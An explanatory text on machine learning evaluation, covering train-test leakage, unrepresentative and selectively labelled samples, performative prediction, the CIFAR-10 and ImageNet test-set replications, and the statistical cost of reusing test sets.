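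Test samples can still depend on the training samples when they come from later in the same recording. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) trained a model to separate the colours of surfaces in a video from the lighting. The model scored 17.65 decibels on randomly chosen frames, 17.28 on later frames of the same scenes, and 16.16 on new scenes, where higher is better. Testing on later frames removed only about a quarter of the gap between random frames and new scenes, because characters, materials and lighting persist throughout a scene.

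### How such splits come to be made

People who know about leakage still make these splits. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people at a car manufacturer who work on software that interprets images from inside and outside the car. The six who build the models or prepare their data had all encountered leakage, at work or in personal and academic projects, and most blamed how they had split the data.

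One engineer pooled the images from different vehicles and randomly assigned 70% to training and 30% to validation. This is standard practice, but it puts images from the same drive in both sets. Another interviewee blamed constant re-splitting, which eventually leaves the developers with no images they haven't trained on. A third deliberately allowed leakage in a pilot study because there was too little data, and the team never released that model.

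Recognising related images can also be difficult. One engineer found that cars had driven through the same place in different directions, producing images that looked different but showed the same scene. Some of the engineers look for such cases by grouping images by GPS position. Others use a pre-trained model to convert each image into a list of numbers, and keep images with similar lists on the same side of the split.

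Several interviewees had noticed leakage because a result looked too good. One became suspicious when a model did well in situations for which the team had little data. The engineers who had encountered leakage at the company said they caught it in feasibility studies or pilots, well before production. But interviews can only uncover leaks that somebody noticed, and a score that is a few points too high may not make anyone suspicious.

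### How common is it?

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which researchers looked for errors in their own fields' machine learning papers. By 2023 they had 22 reviews from 17 fields. Every review found leakage, and together they identified 294 affected papers. By May 2024, their running list at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields, with 648 affected papers.

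They distinguish eight types of leakage. Four are errors of analysis: having no test set, preprocessing the training and test data together, selecting features on both, and using features that would not legitimately be available, such as a drug for high blood pressure when predicting high blood pressure. The other four concern sampling:

- duplicates across the split;
- test cases from before the training cases, when the model is supposed to predict the future;
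- other dependence between training and test cases, such as shared patients;
- a test set that does not represent the population in the claim.

Of the 41 reviews on the running list, 15 report duplicates or dependence between training and test data. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work did not count unrepresentative test sets as leakage. Such a test set creates a distribution gap even if every test case is independent of the training data.

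The count of 648 papers is a lower bound. Fields use different names for the same errors, so Kapoor and Narayanan could not search for reviews systematically. Most reviewers read only the papers and not the code, which may contain more errors. The count also excludes fields that nobody has reviewed.

The count also can't be turned into a rate, because some reviews don't give the number of papers they examined, and researchers may be more likely to review a field in which they already suspect problems. Among reviews that do give totals, the share of affected papers varies a lot. A review of satellite imaging found dependence across the split in all 17 papers it examined, while one in neuroimaging found it in 18 of 122.

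An audit of a fixed collection gives a rate for that collection. The UCR archive is the standard set of benchmarks for classifying time series, such as heart traces or electricity use. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) traced all 128 of its data sets to their sources. AI agents drafted and checked the records, and the researchers settled the disputed cases.

In 41 of the 128 data sets, the test set depended on the training set. Seventeen had at least one test series with an exact copy in the training set, and in another 24 the two sets shared sources, such as the same people. For 65 more, there was too little information to tell. The share with dependent splits could therefore be from 32% to 83%. Only seven data sets had clearly separate sources. The remaining 15 were synthetic or used different periods of the same continuing process.

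Many copies can have little effect on a score. In PowerCons, which asks whether a record of electricity use comes from the warm or the cold season, 67 of the 180 test series also appear in the training set. A classifier called MiniRocket got all of these right, but it also got 99.1% of the others right. In Crop, 16% of the test series have copies. MiniRocket got 99.2% of those right and 72.2% of the rest, so its overall accuracy was 76.6%, 4.4 points higher than on the series without copies. In ElectricDevices, it did much worse on the copied series than on the others, because some identical series have different labels.

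### How much does it raise scores?

Comparing published papers can't isolate the effect of one error, because the papers also differ in their data and models. Roth therefore ran five-fold cross-validation twice on each of up to 2,047 tabular data sets, using the same folds and random seed but adding a deliberate error to one run. The difference in AUC between the two runs measures the effect of that error. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) used the same paired design on eight data sets, with three kinds of model, five random splits and five errors, for 600 comparisons in total.

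The table gives the average increase in AUC points, where one point is 0.01.

| Error | Roth | Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling features on all the data | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Filling gaps with medians from all the data | not reported | −0.1 |
| Selecting features on all the data | 0.1, or 1.8 with many features | 1.9 |
| Replacing categories with their average label in all the data | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Copying test rows into training | 1.3 to 2.6 in flexible models (10% copied) | 1.5 (20% copied) |
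| Choosing the best of ten models on the test set | 4.0 | not tested |
| Randomly splitting time-ordered data | 2.3 | not tested |

The two experiments broadly agree. Scaling features on all the data, which textbooks warn against, has almost no effect because it uses no labels and, in a large data set, the test cases barely change a column's average. Errors that let test labels influence the model have larger effects. In Sharma's experiment, copied rows raised the AUC by 2.6 points for random forests but only 0.7 for logistic regression.

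But averages can hide serious cases. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four political science papers that reported that complex models were far better than logistic regression at predicting civil wars. Three of the papers contained errors in how missing values were filled in, and the fourth used features that stood in for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better.

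Only part of the 4.0 points for choosing among ten models is spurious. The clean version picked a model at random, so some of the difference comes from choosing a model that really is better. Roth estimates that this advantage makes up about 12% of the effect with 2,000 rows and 90% with 10,000, assuming that differences between random seeds are pure noise.

The result for time-ordered data is less certain. Roth compared a random split with training on the past and testing on the future, keeping the amount of training data the same. Of 129 data sets with a column that seemed to record time, only 14 had real timestamps and did not concern exchange rates. On these 14, the random split scored 2.3 points higher on average, but it gave the higher score in only eight. On credit card fraud data, the difference was 12 points with a sample of 20,000 rows and 1.3 points with the full data set. Roth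 used 92 exchange-rate data sets as a control, because past prices should be of little use in predicting future ones. On these, the random split scored 0.6 points lower on average.

Roth also tested the usual 95% confidence interval from cross-validation. For each data set, Roth cross-validated on half the rows and checked whether the interval contained the score on the other half. It did so only 55% of the time, with little difference between small and large data sets. But the score on the other half has its own sampling error. If this error is as large as that of cross-validation, even a perfect 95% interval for the true AUC would contain that score only about 83% of the time. The drop from 83% to 55% is still large and is consistent with the correlated errors that Bates and colleagues found in their simulations. Another cause is that five folds give a poor estimate of the variation between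 folds. Allowing for this with the t distribution raised the 55% to 70%.

We can learn little from these experiments about how much repeated patients or overlapping recordings raise scores. They used mostly small tables and simple yes-or-no predictions, and Roth's median data set had 1,901 rows and 18 features. Four of Sharma's eight data sets had a clean AUC above 0.98, which left almost no room for an increase. Both experiments also copied only a fraction of the test rows. But when a data set has several records per person, a random split can leave almost every test record with another from the same person in the training set. This helps explain why scores rose by 11 AUC points on the voice recordings and by at least 16.7 points of accuracy on the brain recordings.

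Moreover, the clean version in both experiments was itself a random split. If a table contains several rows per patient, that dependence raises the scores of both versions, so subtracting one score from the other largely cancels its effect. Roth could compare a random split with a grouped one on only one data set, about clicks on advertisements, where the random split scored about one point higher. Uploaders remove the columns that identify people or other sources from most public data sets. A developer who downloads such a file can't keep each patient's rows together, or even tell whether any patient appears twice.

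## Why do samples rarely come from the target population?

Even if a developer removes every duplicate and keeps each patient's data in either the training set or the test set, the test patients may not represent the target population. A held-out test's full guarantee requires a random draw from that population, and usually nobody has a list of it to draw from. Collectors use the cases they can reach, which tend to differ from the rest.

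### Collecting what is within reach

Suppose the X-ray developers hope to sell their classifier to every hospital in the country. Their target population is all the chest X-rays those hospitals will take over the next few years. Drawing a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, would require a list of these X-rays. No such list can exist, because the X-rays haven't been taken yet.

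So the developers use their own hospital's archive. Statisticians call this a convenience sample, because the developers chose it for ease of access. They then exclude images from patients who refuse consent. Because radiologists' time is expensive, they may use only images that already have a clear written report. They may also drop images on which radiologists disagree, which removes some of the hardest cases. The whole archive dates from before the classifier goes on sale, so it contains no images from next year's scanners.

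Geneticists train classifiers on databases of labelled genetic variants to separate harmful variants from harmless ones, then apply them to the far larger number of unlabelled variants. *An Approach to Identifying and Quantifying Bias in Biomedical Data* notes that developers have traditionally assumed that the labelled variants represent the unlabelled ones, which may be false.

### Guessing where an image came from

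If two image collections were random samples of the same population, nobody could guess better than chance which one a new image came from. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros tested this in an experiment called "Name That Dataset", training a classifier to identify which of several collections each image came from. According to *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024), the classifier was highly accurate, even though it relied on hand-designed image features. Torralba and Efros also found that a model trained on one collection did well only on that collection. *Assessing Dataset Bias in Computer Vision* (2022) credits them with the first such test across data sets.

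Researchers then spent a decade building larger and more varied collections, and Liu and He repeated the experiment on six of them. They trained a neural network to identify which collection an image came from, using a million images from each, and tested it on 10,000 others from each. With three of the collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp, the network was right for 84.7% of the images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With all six, it was right for 69.2%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters was right for 72.4% on the first three.

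Liu and He tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections from the six. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%, and was above 80% in 16 cases. The other four are the combinations that include both DataComp and LAION, which were built from the same web archive, Common Crawl. Images collected in similar ways were apparently harder for the network to tell apart.

A control experiment split one collection of images at random into several pretend collections, so the network could tell them apart only by memorising which image belonged where. This got harder as the number of images grew.

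The network's success on the real collections shows that they differ too much to all match the same target. It doesn't prove that a model's error would differ between them, because the network might recognise a source by something that doesn't affect how often a model is wrong, such as the usual shape of the source's images. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) lists later uses of the experiment on driving scenes, licence plates, text and 15 public collections of brain scans.

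### How a small bias survives a million test cases

A short derivation shows how much such selection can distort an average. Suppose the target population has N cases, and a fixed model has loss ℓⱼ on case j. Let Rⱼ be 1 if case j gets into the test set and 0 if it doesn't, and let f = n/N be the share of the population that gets in. Write avg for an average over all N cases. The average of R is f, and the average of Rℓ is the total loss on the test cases divided by N, so

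test error = avg(Rℓ) / f

Subtracting the population's error, avg(ℓ), gives

test error − population error = [avg(Rℓ) − avg(R) × avg(ℓ)] / f = cov(R, ℓ) / f

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. R takes only the values 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). With ρ for the correlation between R and ℓ, and σ for the standard deviation of the loss across the population,

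test error − population error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

This identity comes from *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018). It follows from algebra alone, so it holds however the data are collected, as long as the recorded values are correct. The three factors measure data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty.

Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of a population of 100 million cases, and its developers test it on a million of them. The fraction tested, f, is 0.01, so √((1 − f)/f) is 9.95. The standard deviation of the errors, σ, is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. If the correlation between being recorded and being misclassified is −0.005, the bias is −0.005 × 9.95 × 0.3, or about −1.5 points, and the developers measure an error of 8.5%. That bias is about ten times as large as Hoeffding's margin for a million independent cases, which is 0.14 points.

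In this example, a correlation of only −0.005 means that a case the model gets wrong has a 0.85% chance of being in the test set, compared with 1.02% for a case it gets right. Collectors could easily cause a difference of that size by skipping some blurred images.

The effective sample size follows by asking which simple random sample would typically miss by as much. Its variance would be about σ²/n, and setting this equal to the squared bias gives

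effective sample size ≈ f / [(1 − f)ρ²] = 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025) ≈ 404

So the million cases are about as informative as a random sample of 400. Meng found a correlation of this size in a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election, where supporters of Donald Trump were slightly less likely to report their preference. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would give an estimate of Trump's share about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

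In a simple random sample, the correlation is typically about 1/√N, which here is 0.0001. The assumed value is 50 times as large, so the test error is 50 standard errors from the truth. For a given correlation, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the population's size, which Meng calls the law of large populations.

Collecting a second million cases from the same source, with the same preference for easy cases, would leave the measured error at 8.5%. The bias would fall to about 1.05 points if the correlation stayed at −0.005, but in this case the correlation would strengthen to about −0.007. The correlation depends on how much data the developers collect as well as how they collect it, so it isn't a fixed property of a source.

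The developers also can't calculate it from the test set, because R is 1 for every case there. Meng suggests using estimates from similar data whose true average later became known, as happens after an election.

### Vaccination surveys with a known answer

In 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting COVID-19 vaccinations, so statisticians could check surveys that asked people whether they had been vaccinated. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with this count.

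| Survey | Average size | Whom it could reach | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | The 81% of listed households with a known phone number or email address | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited by post, with tablets for people who had no internet | 4.2 points |

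The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and were far from the CDC's figure. Bradley and colleagues estimated that its effective sample size in April was less than 10. As a check on that estimate, a random sample of nine people would typically be off by about 17 percentage points.

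Education is part of the explanation. People with at most a high school education made up 39% of American adults but only 21% of the Facebook sample, even after its organisers reweighted it by age, gender and some other attributes. These people were also less likely to have had the vaccine. But the Census survey adjusted for education and race and was still off by 14 points, so its respondents must have differed from other people of the same education and race.

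The CDC's count also had errors, such as late reports. Bradley and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming the count was off by 5% or 10% in either direction, which is too little to explain errors of 14 and 17 points. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from the Facebook survey's side, objects that the correlation can rise without any change in how people enter the sample, and that it doesn't help judge whether a survey can track trends. The first point is right, as the second million test cases showed. The second is harder to accept here, because the survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so it got the trend wrong too. Its ranking of the states did improve, from a correlation of 0.31 with the CDC's ranking in March to 0.78 in May.

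*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found the same pattern in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 responses was less accurate than a better-designed one with 2,700. Machine learning developers rarely have a reference like the CDC's count to check against.

### Selective labels

Sometimes the collector has a record of every case but learns the outcome of only some. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, give the example of bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if a judge releases that defendant. Developers can therefore test a model that predicts failure to appear only on defendants whom judges thought safe enough to release, although courts would use it on all defendants. Similarly, a bank sees repayment only on the loans it grants, and an employer sees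 job performance only for the people it hires (*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, 2020). *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) describes further cases in child welfare, financial auditing and wildlife conservation. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the data come from the same decision system that people hope to improve.

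A data set can also hide how its samples differ from the target population. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* warns that when hospitals record untested patients as negative, a negative label may mean only that the patient was not tested.

The resulting bias can make a model look better or worse than it is. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) simulated a model with a sensitivity of 0.75, meaning it detects three quarters of the positive cases. The measured sensitivity was 0.85 when easy cases were more likely to have labels, and 0.63 when hard cases were.

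Selection can also make one of two equally good models look worse. *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence* simulates two models that predict which embryos will lead to a pregnancy, both with an AUC of 0.76. A clinic learns the outcome only for embryos it transfers. If the clinic chooses them with the first model, and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.25, the AUC on the transferred embryos is 0.59 for the first model and 0.74 for the second. This is because the selection removed the poor embryos that the first model most easily identified, leaving ones that are hard for it to rank. A new model can therefore seem to beat a clinic's embryologists merely because the embryologists chose the test set.

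In these simulations, selection depended only on information that the developers had, but judges and doctors usually know more than the record contains. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that in such cases, without added assumptions, the data determine only a range of possible results for an algorithm. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for sample selection often fail even without hidden information. For example, if every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, no outcomes exist for such defendants, and reweighting cannot supply them.

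Hidden information can even reverse what a model learns. Suppose 10% of patients have a heart disease that an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical signals, can't detect. Doctors give a definitive test to everyone whose ECG looks abnormal. If the ECG looks normal, they test 90% of the patients with the disease, because of symptoms such as chest pain, and 10% of the others. Among tested patients with abnormal ECGs, 10% have the disease. Of all patients with normal ECGs, 9% are sick and get tested, and another 9% are healthy and get tested, so half of those tested have the disease. A model trained on tested patients will learn that a normal ECG is a sign of the disease, and a held-out test on other tested patients will seem to confirm it.

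Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, looked for this effect at an American hospital. They trained three ECG models on patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries, to predict which patients would then need a stent or bypass surgery. The models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770 on tested patients, who accounted for 2,437 emergency visits. On untested patients, who accounted for 65,854 visits, the models had AUCs of 0.381 to 0.478 for serious heart events within 30 days. An AUC below 0.5 means that patients with higher scores tended to be at lower risk.

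The two sets of figures measure different outcomes, so their difference isn't a clean estimate of the loss. But ECGs contained useful information about the untested patients. Models trained on other data to detect kinds of heart attack that show up better on an ECG had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709 for the same events. A model trained to detect unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. Of the untested patients, 34.3% of the tenth it scored lowest had a serious heart event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest. Schubert and colleagues also ran a simulation that used the same outcome throughout. When 70% of cases were undetectable from the input and testing was strongly selective, even a perfect estimate of risk among tested patients had an AUC of only 0.38 among the untested.

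### Predictions that change their own target

A bank that predicts default will charge risky applicants more interest, and the higher payments make them more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Instead of a single target distribution, they assume one for each possible model, namely the distribution that would arise if people used that model. The error that matters is the model's error on its own distribution. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also called *Performative Prediction*, split it into two parts:

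error in use = error on present data + change in error caused by using the model

A held-out test estimates the first part. Before anyone uses the model, no data exist from which to measure the second.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, which can be restated as a loan example. Half the applicants are risky and default 70% of the time, while the other half default 30% of the time. Once the bank sets interest by forecast, each point the forecast is above or below 50% moves a group's default rate 0.2 points up or down from its original level. The bank's first model correctly forecasts 70% for the risky group, but using that forecast to set interest raises the group's default rate to 74%. The bank retrains and forecasts 74%, which raises the rate to 74.8%. After more rounds, the forecast and the default rate both settle at 75%.

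Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles like this if the loss function has a suitable shape and small changes to the model don't change the population too much. Otherwise it may never settle. The point where it settles need not have the lowest error. The bank would get the lowest average squared error by forecasting 83.3% for the risky group and 16.7% for the other. Those forecasts are too extreme, since the risky group would then default 76.7% of the time, but they push borrowers towards outcomes that are easier to predict. The average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the settling point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A low error in use may therefore mean that the model predicts people well or that it has made them more predictable.

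Economists have argued about such forecasts since 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern held that publishing a forecast would change the economy and so invalidate the forecast. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, some forecast will come true despite its influence. On a graph of outcome against forecast, with both running from 0 to 1, an unbroken curve has to meet the diagonal, where outcome equals forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that one can always find well-calibrated predictions of this kind efficiently, but adds that they aren't always desirable. In the loan example, the 75% forecast is accurate partly because it caused extra defaults.

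*Performative Power* (2022) cites a study of search advertising in which moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first raised its clicks by 21%. So if a system puts an advertisement first because it predicts more clicks, the advertisement will get more clicks whether or not the prediction was good.

In hospitals, doctors often act on a prediction and prevent the predicted event. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the shock doesn't happen, and the prediction looks like a false alarm. According to *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, the resulting bias grows as the model does more to improve patients' outcomes.

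Using a model can also prevent the collection of labels needed to evaluate it. Corbin and colleagues trained models on Stanford hospital records to flag laboratory tests with predictable results that doctors could skip. When doctors follow the advice, they skip the tests with the most predictable results, leaving only the less predictable ones for later evaluation. In a simulated deployment, the measured AUC fell as much as 20% below the true one, which could lead a hospital to withdraw a model that was working.

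A test can also make a harmful model look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that has given radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and now wants to treat fewer. It uses a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only patients with a good forecast, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it helped most. They die sooner, as the model predicted, which raises its AUC.

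## What happened when researchers collected the same test set twice?

Even if a test set doesn't represent the population a model will serve, a second test set collected in the same way should give about the same score. In 2019, Recht and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the test sets of two famous image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every model they tried did worse on the new images. Most of the drop seems to have come from how they chose the new images, rather than from the more obvious cause, a decade of tuning models on the old test images.

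### Copying the recipe

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. They come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that other researchers gathered by entering about 75,000 nouns into search engines. Paid students picked out suitable pictures for CIFAR-10, and its creators checked them.

Recht and colleagues went back to Tiny Images, traced each CIFAR-10 picture to its noun, and selected new pictures from the same nouns in the same proportions. The proportions matter because each class mixes pictures from different nouns. The most common noun in the airplane class, for example, is "stealth bomber". One member of the team took the students' role and chose about 9,000 candidates, and another took the creators' role and removed the unclear ones. The final test set had 2,000 images.

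The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Most papers report accuracy on the validation images, so Recht and colleagues tried to reproduce that set. Nearly all of its images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The team downloaded 208,145 candidate images from Flickr, mostly from the year after ImageNet's 2012 release, because ImageNet might have already included most of the good photographs from its own period. They sorted search results by date because Flickr's relevance ranking might rely on a model trained on ImageNet.

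Recht and colleagues filtered their candidate images through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, as ImageNet's creators had done. Workers saw grids of 48 images and selected the ones that showed a given class, and at least ten workers judged each image. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it. It was high for African elephants and low for nails, which workers often confused with fingernails.

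The grids also included some of the old validation images, so the same workers judged both. For each class, the team then sampled ten new images with the same distribution of selection frequencies as the old ones. The average selection frequency was 0.73 for the new images and 0.71 for the old. The team checked every new image by hand and ran no models until the set was final.

### Every model scored lower

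The table shows a few of the models, from the best to some of the weakest.

| Collection | Model | Old accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (smallest version) | 83.3 | 67.9 | 15.4 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
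| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues equate the ImageNet loss to about five years of progress. The best model from 2018 had the correct label among its five guesses for 96% of the old images and 90% of the new ones. That 90% falls between the scores of the 2013 and 2014 ImageNet competition winners, which were 89% and 93%.

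The order of the models hardly changed. Of the 34 models tested on CIFAR-10, none moved by more than four places. A straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old one, with both in percent:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point that a model gained on the old CIFAR-10 images was therefore worth about 1.7 points on the new ones.

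### Looking for the cause

Sampling error is too small to explain these drops. Even at 99.99% confidence, the margin for 10,000 images is at most 2 points.

Later models' advantage over older models grew on the new images, which is evidence against adaptivity, the explanation for the drop that had seemed more likely. If researchers had overfitted the original test set, the advantage should have shrunk, because later models had more tuning behind them and their original scores should have been the most inflated.

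The slopes make this argument look stronger than it is. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a classifier that is already near the top loses fewer points on a harder test. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulties are normally distributed and all rise by the same amount, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls by the same amount for every classifier.

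Shifting the three CIFAR-10 models in the table by the same 0.47 on that scale would give accuracies of 95.3%, 85.2% and 69.0%, close to the measured 95.5%, 85.2% and 67.9%. A uniformly harder test would thus produce roughly the observed slope, which is well above 1. The better evidence against adaptivity is that the shift is about as large for the weakest models as for the best.

Recht and colleagues concede that reusing the test set might have inflated all the scores by about the same amount, which a comparison between models can't reveal.

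They also tested several other explanations on CIFAR-10:

- About 8% of the old test images had near duplicates in the training set, but this explains only 0.6 points of a typical 8-point drop.
- Retuning one network's settings raised its accuracy on the new images from 85.3% to just 85.8%.
- Adding half of the new images to the training data raised its accuracy on the other half by at most 0.5 points.
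- Nine graduate students labelled the images that models found hardest in each set, and on average did no worse on the new ones.

Cross-validation did not reveal the drop in accuracy either, because every fold came from the old CIFAR-10 data. One network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on every fold, but 84.9% on the new images.

The team also trained a network to tell old CIFAR-10 images from new ones, much as Liu and He did with larger collections. The network was right at most 53.1% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing, although it had only 3,200 images to learn from. Yet ResNet-110's error rose from 6.5% on the old images to 14.8% on the new ones. Two test sets can therefore differ a lot in difficulty even when a network trained this way can't reliably tell them apart.

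That left a distribution gap, and on ImageNet the team showed how easily one arises. They built two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates, again with correct labels. On the main set, which matched the old selection frequencies, average accuracy was 11.8 points below the old score. It was 3.2 points below on a set sampled from images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points above on a set of the ten most-selected images in each class. The choice of sampling rule therefore moved accuracy by about 14 points, as much as the whole range between the networks developed since AlexNet.

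### How noisy matching let harder images in

Selection frequency strongly affects the score, but the score still changed when researchers matched it. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why. Ten workers give only a rough measurement of how often people in general would select an image, and matching on a rough measurement introduces a bias.

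They compare it to matching two piles of coins, one whose coins always land heads and one whose coins are fair. If you toss every coin ten times and, from the fair pile, keep only those that land heads every time, the two piles will have the same record, but the coins you kept are still fair. Likewise, most Flickr candidates are mediocre examples of their class, so one that eight of ten workers select often got that score by chance. An old ImageNet image with the same score is less likely to have got it by chance, because ImageNet's creators had already removed most of the mediocre images.

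A small model shows the size of the effect. Let s be an image's true selection frequency. Suppose s follows a Beta(a, b) distribution among the Flickr candidates and Beta(a + 1, b) in ImageNet, which means that ImageNet favours images in proportion to s. If t of n workers select a candidate, matching accepts it with a probability proportional to the ratio of t's frequency in ImageNet to its frequency among the candidates. This ratio is proportional to a + t. Since t averages ns, an image's overall chance of acceptance is proportional to a + ns. The ns part favours good images just as ImageNet does, but the constant a admits candidates regardless of quality. The result is a mixture:

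new set = n/(n + a + b) × ImageNet + (a + b)/(n + a + b) × unfiltered candidates

With ten workers and a = b = 2, 10/14 of the new set follows ImageNet's distribution and 4/14 follows the unfiltered pool's. The true average selection frequency is 0.60 in ImageNet, 0.50 in the pool and 0.57 in the new set. But the votes used for matching average 0.60 in both ImageNet and the new set, so they don't show this difference. With 40 workers, the share that follows the unfiltered pool falls to 4/44, or 9%.

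Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 new workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new, whereas the new set had scored slightly higher before. Both figures are higher than before, probably because this study admitted only workers with good records. The bias also appears in the original votes, where matching with five workers per image instead of ten widened the accuracy drop from 12 points to 14.

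Finally, they estimated how models would have done if the true selection frequencies of the two test sets had matched. Reweighting the new images by the 40 workers' votes reduced the accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Because these votes are still noisy, they also fitted a statistical model of the true frequencies, which reduced the drop to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. Another correction, with different assumptions, gave 4.6. The slope of the line fell from 1.13 to 1.01, plus or minus 0.09, so better models' gains on the original test set still carried over in full to the new one but were no longer larger there.

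Test-set reuse could account for some of the remaining 3.6 points, but so could further problems with the matching. Two groups of workers, several years apart, approved the old images, but only one group approved the new ones. If the two groups judged by slightly different standards, the old images would be easier to classify.

Nobody can repeat ImageNet's collection exactly. Its papers don't give the level of agreement required for each class, and the workers from 2010 to 2012 are no longer available. Even within ImageNet, the training images came from several search engines, while the validation images came almost entirely from Flickr.

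### What reusing a test set costs in theory

Suppose developers fix k models before they see any scores, then test them all on the same n cases. The chance that at least one score misses by e or more is at most the sum of the separate chances, so Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(any miss ≥ e) ≤ 2k exp(−2ne²)

With 10,000 test examples, the 95% margin of error is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. The margin grows this slowly as long as no score influences the next model.

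Adaptive choices can inflate test scores far more. Suppose the labels are coin flips, so no model can be expected to beat 50% on new cases. A developer submits 1,000 lists of random guesses, and by luck each scores slightly above or below 50%. The developer reverses every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, then combines all the lists by majority vote. Each list now agrees with the test labels slightly more often than not, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined list gets about 60% of the 10,000 test cases right, but only 50% of new cases. With 10,000 submissions, it would get about 79% of the test cases right.

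The false gain from this attack grows like √(k/n). *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) credits the attack to Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt and notes that test results stop indicating quality once k is much larger than n.

*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes a defence that Hardt developed with Cynthia Dwork and four others. Developers may use the training data freely, but they learn about the held-out data only through an algorithm that satisfies differential privacy, meaning that no single case can noticeably change its answers. One way to achieve this is to add random noise to each score, which can hide the differences of about half a point that the attack depends on. The number of safe uses then grows roughly as the square of the number of held-out cases, instead of in proportion to it.

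In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt also proposed a simpler rule for competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it clearly beats the team's previous best, so most submissions reveal little about the test set. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the rule has a weakness that allows severe overfitting when the test set is small.

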